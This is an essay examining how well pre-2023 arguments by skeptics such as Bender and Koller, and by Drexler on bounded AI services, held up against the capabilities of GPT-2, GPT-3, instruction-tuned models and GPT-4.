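Bender and Koller's thesis about what meaning is cannot be tested as stated, as their own discussion of machine translation shows. They write that if a system trained only on separate texts in each language became as accurate as one trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is consistent with their definitions, but it means that an apparent counterexample changes their view of the task but not their thesis.

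Bender and Koller's main prediction was that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but they specified neither the test nor a date. A model could pass any number of tests without refuting the prediction, because it might still fail another. According to Michael, the two linguists also emphasized different things when questioned. Koller expected unrestricted conversation to expose the learner eventually, whereas Bender said that whether O could fool A wasn't really the point, and that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input.

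Bender and Koller make a much more definite prediction in an appendix. They report that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argue that the problem is beyond "any pure LM". A model trained only on text prediction could clearly refute this by solving the problem. GPT-2's failure was poor evidence for the claim, though. As Michael and later nost objected, a wrong continuation doesn't show that the ability is absent.

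Bender and Koller compared the field to a climber who gains height every year but may be on the wrong hill. They had reason to worry about how the field measured progress. BERT had scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao altered the test so that particular words no longer revealed the answer. On another dataset, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that BERT had relied on shortcuts such as word overlap between two sentences, and it did far worse than chance when the shortcuts led to the wrong answer. Bender and Koller recommended harder tests, evaluation across many tasks, and as much scrutiny of successes as of errors.

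None of this advice depends on the thesis. A researcher who thinks that text can teach meaning might still want better tests, and one who accepts the thesis might still think that large language models are the quickest route to useful machines. Bender and Koller hedged the advice more than the thesis. They wrote that language models "may well end up being important components" of a full solution, and that researchers can be sure only in hindsight whether they were climbing the right hill.

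### Other skeptics and their reasons

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Experience Grounds Language* without relying on a strict definition. They describe five "World Scopes", each of which gives a learner more to go on than the last: curated collections of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. They grant that models have learned rich syntax and semantics from text, but argue that perception matters because people don't write down what they assume everyone can see. In their view, action matters because watching cannot replace trying things out, and social life matters because speakers learn the force of a word from its effect on other people. They also observe that the usual training loss gives little weight to rare events, which is close to nost's worry about the detective novel.

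Bisk and colleagues supported their argument with scores on LAMBADA, a benchmark of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, about ten times larger than the biggest of these, gained 8 points. Bisk and colleagues called this impressive but saw diminishing returns, with a quarter of the test still unsolved. Their figures don't really show diminishing returns, since an elevenfold increase in size from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG had brought a few points and the next tenfold increase brought 8. In an earlier version of the paper, they had written that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted that line in the GPT-3 paper and disagreed, reporting the 8-point gain and a score of 86% when the prompt included examples.

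In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that GPT-3 had no model of the world, meaning an internal account of objects, people and events that a reader updates while reading. They held that it had learned how words go with other words, but had "no sense whatsoever about how those words relate to the world". The education researcher Stephen Downes replied that the mistakes in their examples were linguistic mistakes that happened to correspond to factual errors. The disagreement matters for forecasting because more text might fix linguistic mistakes, but would not be expected to supply a world model that text cannot teach.

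*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published in 2021, is mostly about matters other than meaning, including the environmental impact of training, undocumented data and the biases that models pick up from the web. The famous phrase in its title describes a system that strings together forms it has seen, according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". The paper relies on the octopus argument for this claim and adds little to it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* makes the fair point that concerns about grounding, data and scale do not imply that the pretraining objective limits what a deployed system can do.

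In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that language is a compressed, low-bandwidth way of passing on knowledge. They argued that it works because speaker and listener already share a great deal of non-linguistic understanding, so a system trained on words alone would remain shallow. Because this claim concerns what text contains, evidence about what models learn from text bears on it directly.

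The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made a different objection in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*. They contrasted the human mind, which builds explanations from small amounts of data, with programs that extract correlations from enormous amounts. They thought such programs could learn languages impossible for humans as easily as possible ones, and could describe and predict but not identify what could not be the case. Their objection was that the learner has too few constraints, whereas Bender and Koller's was that text contains too little information to teach meaning. Adding a camera or a robot arm might therefore answer the octopus argument but not this one. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* accordingly treats a lack of grounding and a lack of symbolic structure as separate criticisms.

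Only some of these writers committed themselves to a prediction that a later model could contradict.

| Source | Prediction about what models would fail to do | How easy it is to score |
|---|---|---|
| Bisk and colleagues, 2020 | Even a learner with text and video, but no experience of acting, would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee | Clear question, though one right answer proves little |
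| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Mainly a diagnosis of GPT-3 | By their own account, they chose hard prompts and dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 had answered well, so the failures show no overall rate |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021 | No specific ability ruled out | Mostly warnings about harm and research priorities |
| LeCun, 2022 | However large it grew, a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Clear for a model trained only on text |
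| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023 | Such programs "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to people | Easy to check, but hedged |

LeCun gave his example in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it because no text contains the information. His prediction is the boldest in the table and the easiest to refute.

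### Replies on the definitions

Sahlgren and Carlsson named their paper after what they saw as the skeptics' mistake of treating "meaning" and "understanding" as names for one thing that a system either has or lacks. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Structural understanding lets someone use words coherently together, referential understanding lets someone pick out the things words stand for, and social understanding lets someone work out what a speaker wants. Bender and Koller's definition mostly captures the social kind. Language models are designed to acquire the structural kind, and Sahlgren and Carlsson saw no theoretical reason to deny that it counts as understanding.

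They also found the formula for meaning too neat. It treats intents as items that one can list, although it is unclear whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole novel, and speakers are not always the best judges of what they meant. They argued that the definition absurdly implies that a scripted chatbot for booking restaurant tables understands language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension scores, because the chatbot can sort customers' requests into a few intents. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot recovers only a handful of intents from a handful of expressions, which is a tiny part of M.

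Sahlgren and Carlsson's argument about effects is harder to answer. People could not communicate in words if their intentions had no effect on the words they chose, so a model that reads enough text can learn the traces those intentions leave. Bender and Koller concede something close to this when they say that language models learn a "reflection" of meaning. The remaining question is whether a sufficiently detailed reflection would still be missing something, and Sahlgren and Carlsson thought skeptics should have to name a task that would show it. They also forecast that people would soon habitually say that machines understand and misunderstand them. Even if people do come to talk that way, it would not show that the machines understand.

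Michael took a position between the two sides. He thought that Bender and Koller's claim about behaviour, read literally, was narrow and had few practical consequences, but that their distinction pointed to a real problem in using these models. A model trained on text may have learned which claims are common in encyclopaedias, which ones American schools teach and which ones newspapers report. These sets of claims overlap heavily with the truth and with each other, but the training objective does not distinguish the true claims from the false ones. The builders of a question-answering system based on such a model still have to specify what counts as a fact.

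Later writers still disagree about the standard. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) dismisses demands for "deep structure" and "grounded meaning" as requirements that come from the critics' own theories. Moore had earlier offered a more useful division, based on what evidence would settle the question under each view. He wrote that some, including Bender and Koller, see understanding as a mapping from form to meaning, which no behaviour can establish. Others equate understanding with reliable communication, so for them behavioural tests are enough. Moore himself thought that a system understands a person if its internal representations are similar enough to that person's, so researchers may also have to examine those representations.

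On that view, he accepted that enough data and parameters could in principle produce a system that writes indistinguishably from a human, and he doubted only that anyone could afford it. Extrapolating from PaLM, a large Google language model, he estimated that perfect scores on a range of English tasks would take about 4 trillion parameters and roughly a billion dollars, which seemed infeasible to him in 2022.

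## The case for many bounded services

The optimists and the skeptics disagreed about what a single model could learn from text. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead considered how AI's abilities would be organised if it could eventually do almost any task. He argued that a growing collection of services would have these abilities, rather than one general-purpose machine. Drexler, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had shared most of the text as online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

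Drexler accepted that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but he argued that this would not require an "AGI agent", his term for a single artificial general intelligence that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on AI risk mostly imagined this happening inside one such agent, and Drexler was arguing against that view. Its best-known treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

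### Services that build other services

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation and internet search are services, and so is the part of a self-driving car that supplies a plan to the part that steers. No fixed list of services would amount to general intelligence, because new tasks keep appearing. A general system has to be able to acquire new abilities. Drexler treats this as one more service, that of building a new service when someone wants it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

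1. Suppose that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate all of AI research and development.
4. Automated development can then supply a new service for any task, including further development tasks.

Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI.

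The argument depends mostly on its first step, which he offers as a hypothesis for people who take advanced AI seriously. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do all human tasks has no reason to accept the conclusion. The steps would also hold equally well if one huge agent did all the development, so the case against such an agent needs other arguments.

One of these arguments depends on the difference between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he already does something well. In people the two go together, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed copy that performs its task without learning anything further. Building translators and translating can likewise be done by separate programs, neither of which needs the other's ability. AI can therefore improve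 the way cars do, through a development process outside the product. Drexler concludes that such a process can produce agents but doesn't need them to run.

His evidence was that researchers had already automated parts of their own work. By 2017 they were using machine learning to design neural networks and to tune the settings that control training. People still had to define the range of designs the program would search, and he expected that task and more fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

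A longer example in the report concerns engineering design. A conversational front end turns the customer's words and sketches into an informal description of what the customer wants. A second component turns that description into technical specifications. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results, and a shared library keeps useful designs for later projects. Each component finishes its part and passes on the result. The whole process could easily seem to the customer like a conversation with one assistant.

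### Why he expected specialisation

The four steps do not rule out a single system that performs every service. Drexler gave several reasons, of varying strength, for expecting specialisation instead.

The simplest argument for many bounded services is that different services need different skills. Driving a car and proving a theorem have little in common, so no single service will need every skill, and the world needs a general ability to add new services. This is plausible, but it only shows that a system doesn't need to do everything. A developer might still find it convenient to build one that can do a great deal.

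His second reason was complexity. An agent that could do anything would need the equivalent of every service inside it, a way to coordinate them, and a complete AI research programme for improving itself. It would also need a single set of goals that led it to do all the useful things and none of the harmful ones. According to Drexler, accounts of such agents don't explain where these functions come from, and usually assume some breakthrough in machine learning. He argued that this assumption doesn't remove the requirements, and that the same breakthrough could be assumed for services too.

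Drexler's argument is a good reply to people who thought that a self-improving agent would be simpler to build than a whole research industry. It is much weaker against the optimists' view of language models. Branwen agreed that a model needs all these abilities to predict text well, but thought that training would produce them without engineers having to list them. If he was right, a single network might contain as much complexity as a thousand services and still be easier to build. The two men disagreed about whether engineers or training would supply the structure, and Drexler's argument doesn't settle that.

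Drexler considered end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once on the final result they want. This had worked very well for games and simulated movement. But he questioned what it would mean to train one system this way to hold conversations, drive cars and carry out AI research, because he could not see what inputs, outputs and objective would train all of those tasks efficiently. Researchers were already finding it hard to transfer skills between fairly similar video games. He concluded that the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine focused ones.

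The month after the report came out, Radford and colleagues proposed one possible answer to his question with GPT-2, which used text input, text output and a single training objective for every task.

Drexler supported his conclusion with the example of a child who runs after a ball. This is rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so a system that learned about people only by driving might handle it badly. It would do better if it drew on a component that had learned about human behaviour in many settings. But the example mainly shows the danger of learning from too narrow a range of experience, so it might also support using a network trained on nearly everything.

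Drexler's most definite claim rested on efficiency. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because designing a machine well for one purpose removes what that purpose doesn't need. In the same way, he wrote, "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Abilities outside the task use memory and computation, so a developer who wants to save both will remove them. He also wrote that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", though he allowed that the edges could be fuzzy. The argument assumes that the developer has one bounded task in mind. It gives no reason to expect a narrow system if the developer wants a wide range of tasks, or if learning many tasks together reduces the resources needed to learn each one.

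Drexler's last reason was an analogy with human organisations. Large companies do what no one person can by dividing knowledge and labour. Chemists and accountants can train separately and at the same time because neither needs to know much of what the other is learning. Drexler thought that similar considerations would apply to machines, and that trying to make one system cover all human knowledge would bring diminishing returns. He found it difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean on that scale. He admitted that people specialise partly because they learn slowly, which is a human limitation, but he did not ask how much this weakens the analogy.

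To show how separate services could add up to something general, he suggested picturing tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers some region, and a broader service is a larger tile. Software can search such a space using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items near each other. An existing method could find the 100 nearest neighbours of an item among more than 10 million in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. A request that fell on a tile would go to that service, and one that fell in a gap would go to a slower service that trained a new system. If that failed, the request would go to a still slower service that did new research.

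The tiles can be any size, so the picture is flexible but hard to refute. Even a network that covered half of all tasks would count as one very large tile. A scorer therefore has to judge the forecast by its claims about what developers would find efficient.

### A translator that knows about everything

Machine translation was Drexler's main example of how a system could know a great deal and still do only one thing. To translate any text as well as a good human translator, a system would need to know about people's motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. He expected developers to have strong incentives to add more of this knowledge, and thought that training on ever larger and broader collections of text could improve translation. But the task keeps the same form:

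T : string → string

Google's translation system took in a string of characters and returned its translation, which completed the task. The system had no goal beyond translating that string, and making the system more intelligent would not give it another.

The evidence came from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google had trained a neural network on tens of millions of sentence pairs and reported quality approaching that of average human translators. It then trained one network, with little change to the design, to translate 12 language pairs in both directions. This network had 278 million parameters, the same as the single-pair version, and performed "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. It was a small case of one general system doing the work of several specialised ones, and Drexler called its success surprising.

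Google's researchers also examined the numbers the network produced internally after reading a sentence. These encodings were similar for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, and clearly different for sentences with different meanings. Drexler thought the natural interpretation was that the encodings represented meaning in a form largely independent of any language. Bender and Koller would presumably accept the result but object to the word "meaning", because knowing that two sentences match is different from knowing what either is about.

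Another Google system had a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, called experts, out of a pool of thousands. Nobody assigned the experts their roles, but during training they came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. Google could build models of up to 137 billion parameters this way with little loss of efficiency. Drexler expected later systems to have modules for subjects such as chemistry, history or mathematics, with soft boundaries, so that a module for chemistry textbooks could draw on what others had learned about mathematics. He took the experts as evidence that specialisation arises even in tasks that look indivisible. This is fair, but Google trained all the experts together, with one objective, as parts of one network, so the result supports division of labour inside a model and gives little support to separate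 services.

Another problem is that the form string → string restricts a system less than the example suggests. A question and its answer are also strings, and so are a request for a computer program and the program. Google's system stuck to translation because Google had trained it on sentence pairs. Drexler partly recognised this when he noted that nobody had formally defined translation, and that the training data, the objective and the resource limits defined the task implicitly. If so, broader data and a broader objective can define a much broader task without changing the form.

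Drexler also used translation to estimate how much computing power general ability might need. Translating one sentence per second took about 100 billion operations per second, or one ten-thousandth of the capacity of a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017. He guessed that a person uses up to 1% of the brain's activity for the equivalent work, leaving aside broader understanding of the text. The machine would then have 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 times the capacity of the brain. Similar estimates for vision and speech gave ratios of 100 and 1,000, and Drexler judged it likely that affordable machines already equalled or exceeded the brain in raw capacity. The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If the right share were 0.01%, the machine and the brain would be equal. He acknowledged this uncertainty, and he did not claim that the software existed. His estimate makes human-level ability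 look much closer than Branwen's extrapolation from GPT-3 did, although Branwen was estimating the computing needed to train a model and Drexler mainly the computing needed to run one.

### What he foresaw about language

Several of Drexler's expectations about language look perceptive for 2019. He took for granted that systems would gain broad knowledge from large, open-ended collections of text. He advised anyone thinking about advanced AI to assume that machines would understand natural language well enough for people to define tasks and give feedback in it. This understanding could be imperfect, since conversation and large bodies of text would help resolve ambiguities. But in his account the instructions mostly go to a service that develops a system for the task, whereas GPT-3 receives instructions in a zero-shot prompt and does the task itself.

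He expected neural networks to use ordinary software as people do, through interfaces at least as good, for instance to run physical simulations or do symbolic mathematics. The easier gains he listed for programming included adapting existing code and completing what a programmer had begun to type.

His most detailed proposal was for models that predict what people approve of. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that nearly everything people have written concerns someone doing something and others having opinions about it. News, novels, court records, advice columns, moral philosophy and video would all serve as training data. The public could then try to fool the model with strange cases, and the cases that succeeded would become new training examples. Other systems would consult the model before acting. Because it would judge only the consequences a system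 had predicted, it would help against perverse plans but not unforeseen accidents.

Post-training on human ratings only partly resembles this. The ratings change the model that gave the answers, whereas Drexler mostly had in mind a separate component that learned from existing writing and could check many different systems. He did cite a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a system learned difficult tasks from a human observer's approval. He seems to deserve credit for foreseeing the general idea, but not for the method that produced ChatGPT.

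### Description, forecast and advice

Drexler said openly that his model both described AI development and recommended a way of doing it. It was "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", in the words of the workshop slides. He thought it fortunate that the two aligned, because developers adopt safety advice more readily when it matches what they are already doing. But the combination makes the forecast harder to score. If developers had built one general agent, a defender could have said that they had ignored the advice, rather than accept a critic's view that the forecast had failed.

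| Kind of claim | Example from Drexler's report | How it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Description | AI in use provides services such as translation and face recognition | Easy to check, but true of 2019 whatever happened next |
| Forecast about specialisation | An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path | Clear for a system built only to translate, unclear for one built for many tasks |
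| Forecast about order | Highly capable services will, or "readily could", come before highly capable agents | Not testable by the end of 2023, since it has no date and "readily could" allows the opposite order |
| Recommendation | Developers should deliberately keep to the service model | Not a forecast |

The specialisation claims are therefore the main part that evidence from language models can test.

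### Robin Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson had a similar expectation. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson argued that such a leap was unlikely and expected AI to progress through the slow accumulation of many separate tools from many sources.

Hanson's claim is about the size and spread of advances, while Drexler's is about how the resulting abilities are arranged, so one could be right and the other wrong. For example, many small improvements by many laboratories might add up to a single very general model, or a sudden breakthrough might produce many specialised services. Like Drexler, Hanson set no date, and people can disagree about how big a step must be to count as one large advance.

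### What Drexler did not claim

Drexler left open whether many competing firms would develop AI, though readers sometimes take the service model as a prediction that they would. He wrote that research in 2019 was spread over many independent groups and could stay that way, but that automation would probably increase the advantages of large companies with their own tools. He added that one leader might pull far ahead if progress accelerated steeply. He held that neither outcome would change how the work divides into tasks, so the dominance of a few firms by 2023 is not evidence against his model.

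He also accepted that people might build agents. He thought the dream of AGI was so widely shared that someone would probably realise it "unless actively prevented", but he claimed that agents would add little practical value once comprehensive services existed. He allowed for large and complex services, expecting their architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", and he accepted that training in human-like environments might be essential for some abilities. One of the services he had in mind was a seamless interface to all the others, so the fact that users talk to a single chatbot does not refute him. His forecast depends on how the work is divided behind that interface.

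He set no timetable, writing that the model needs no assumptions about how fast or in what order research is automated. He also acknowledged that services are not inherently safe. Criminals could use them, companies could make them addictive, and interacting services could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. He warned that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

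## Where the breadth of abilities came from

Drexler expected developers to reach broad abilities by combining focused systems, while the optimists expected a single network to learn them by predicting text. In 2018 neither side had much evidence, because most language systems still did one task each. By 2023 one model could translate, write programs and pass professional exams. The optimists attributed this to a single training objective and large scale, but developers had also changed the training data and added new stages of training.

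### One task, one model

Wang, Singh and colleagues wrote in *GLUE* (2018) that most models for text longer than a single word were designed for one task and did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their benchmark combined nine existing English tests. In one, a model judges whether a film review is favourable, and in several others it compares two sentences, for instance to decide whether the first implies the second. The largest test had 393,000 training examples and the smallest had 634, so a model that could apply what it had learned elsewhere should have had a clear advantage.

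One model trained on all nine tests did only slightly better than separate models, and its overall score was low. The models did well when particular words indicated the answer and badly when the answer depended on logic. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not imply the first.

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) rewrote ten tasks as questions about a passage. Translation, for example, became "What is the translation from English to German?" One network could then learn all ten tasks without any task-specific parts. They compared it with ten copies of the same network, each trained on a single task. Each task is scored out of 100, so the sum in the last row is out of 1,000.

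| Task | Separate networks | One network for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| Summarising news | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| English to German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Finding kinds of fact that were absent from training | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Sum over all ten tasks | 586.1 | 571.7 |

The joint network came close to the separate networks' combined total with a tenth of the parameters, and it was much better at finding new kinds of fact. But its translation score fell by almost half, and the new material it handled well was close to what it had been trained on. After training on film reviews, it labelled Amazon and Yelp reviews correctly a little over 80% of the time without further training. One system was already doing several jobs, but people had chosen every job and collected the examples.

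Radford and colleagues argued in the GPT-2 paper that training on hand-built datasets would not scale as a way to teach a system to take on new tasks. Each dataset counts as a single example of a task, and the two largest projects had used 10 and 17 datasets. Machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and building thousands of datasets by hand was impractical. The web, however, contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a politician's words in French and then explains in English what they mean.

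### What GPT-2 could and couldn't do

GPT-2's best evidence for this idea was its performance on reading comprehension, where it scored 55 against about 89 for people. But Radford and colleagues found that even there the model often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

The other tests went worse. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 wrote. These averaged 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with a human summary, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0 and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0. So GPT-2 had learned, just by predicting web pages, that summaries tend to follow "TL;DR:", although it was bad at writing them.

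GPT-2 scored 5 on the standard translation scale from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Radford and colleagues were surprised it did this well, because they had removed pages in other languages and found only about 10 megabytes of French left in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 answered 4% of factual questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest of the four models in the paper. The questions were hard, and Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right.

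OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called these abilities "rudimentary", and the paper described them as "far from use-able" in practice. A reader in February 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the method worked but was not yet useful. The case for optimism depended on scores rising with model size, over a range of only about 13-fold.

### What GPT-3 added

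Brown and colleagues extended that range to 1,400-fold. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. The data and the objective stayed the same, so differences between the models come from size. The scores below are for the largest model. The translation scores use the same scale as GPT-2's.

| Test | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system, trained for the task |
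|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Secondary school reading exams (RACE) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

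GPT-3 was far better than GPT-2 on every task they shared, and it beat specialised systems on a few, though Brown and colleagues doubted that the French to English comparison used a strong rival. On other tasks it was still far behind. It seemed weak in general at comparing two sentences, and it did no better than chance on a test of whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that people wrote to fool models. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it, and only the largest did noticeably better.

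Most scores rose smoothly with size, but arithmetic scores jumped between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot use often grew with size too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text. That explanation fits the comparison across the eight models well, but it fits the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 less well because the training text changed along with the size. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, so some of its gain in translation must come from having text in those languages to learn from.

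*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), an online post, extrapolated GPT-3's scores on 63 tests and concluded that about half the skills would gain little from larger models. One commenter replied that some of those scores were already close to 100% and so had to level off. Another thought that the standard translation measure missed most of what GPT-3 could do, such as translating Chinese poetry and annotating its historical references. The tests that the post expected to stall included HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions. GPT-3 scored 79.3%, and people score 95.6%. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, though GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than size.

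### The choice of text

OpenAI filtered the web text it used for training, so Branwen's description of GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* as a model trained "in the dumbest way possible" on random dumps of web text fits the training objective but not the data. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected only pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit with at least three upvotes or so. For GPT-3, it started from 45 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%, by choosing pages that resembled text of known quality and removing duplicates.

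OpenAI also sampled some sources far more heavily than their size alone would suggest. The newer collection of pages linked from Reddit made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the tokens used to train GPT-3. Training covered Wikipedia more than three times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

This selection of text was engineering, and probably important, because Brown and colleagues had found that lightly filtered web text was of lower quality. It differed from the engineering in decaNLP because Radford and colleagues selected for good writing in general, to avoid guessing in advance which tasks the model would face. The optimists' case still holds if "scale" includes a lot of work on what to scale.

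Code is a harder case, since developers added it with a task in mind. GPT-3 had picked up some programming from ordinary web pages, and Branwen was impressed that it could write mostly working JavaScript tutorials. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this more strictly by writing 164 programming problems and running each answer against unit tests. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model with 12 billion parameters further trained on public code from GitHub, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. The further training used the same objective, next-token prediction, so the optimists were right about the method. But Codex beat a model 15 times its size because it had been trained on much more code, and adding parameters to GPT-3 alone could not have produced that result.

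### Training on instructions

A pretrained model continues text. If someone types a question, it may continue with another question, because web pages contain lists of questions. Pretraining does little to teach a model to carry out a plain request because, as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* points out, following instructions, like reasoning, lowers the loss only occasionally.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model, FLAN, on more than 60 existing datasets, each rewritten as instructions in ordinary English. Before testing it on one type of task, they excluded every dataset of that type from the fine-tuning. Given no examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none. It beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on six datasets even when GPT-3 was given examples. These six included ANLI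 and another test of whether one sentence implies another. GPT-3 had been weak on such tests, so a model of that size could evidently do much better at comparing sentences than it appeared to after pretraining alone.

FLAN resembled decaNLP, with sixty tasks in place of ten, but it started from a model that had already been trained on a large part of the web. Collecting tasks by hand was effective after that training. When Wei and colleagues varied the setup, they found that the number of datasets, the use of natural-language instructions and the size of the model all mattered.

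InstructGPT, OpenAI's version, relied on people rather than existing datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, many of them submitted by OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored higher.

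Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Taken alone, this last result suggests that post-training improves answers more than a hundredfold increase in size does.

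This result is about preference, however, and people often prefer a short, relevant answer to a page of fluent text that ignores the request. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives a useful comparison on a task with a right answer, which was to remove the offensive words from a sentence. The figures are percentages correct.

| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
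|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

On this task, size made nearly all the difference, with almost none coming from the tuning. This is only one task, but the result is consistent with how much computation each stage used. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. Instruction training seems mostly to have made existing abilities available to people who simply ask, which mattered enormously for the public. Branwen later described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web page.

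### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 along with its scores on exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* put the model at about the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. But GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the website Codeforces.

The report also compares GPT-4 before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. This is probably the clearest evidence for the optimists. However, it covers only multiple-choice questions and comes from the developer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pretraining text contained.

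The first of two good objections to the headline scores was that the training data might include the questions. Such leaks are hard to avoid. A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and retraining would have cost too much. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for matching strings and reported the lower score whenever removing the matching questions made a difference, but that kind of search misses reworded questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew attention to a test by the engineer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before its training data ended and none out of ten newer ones.

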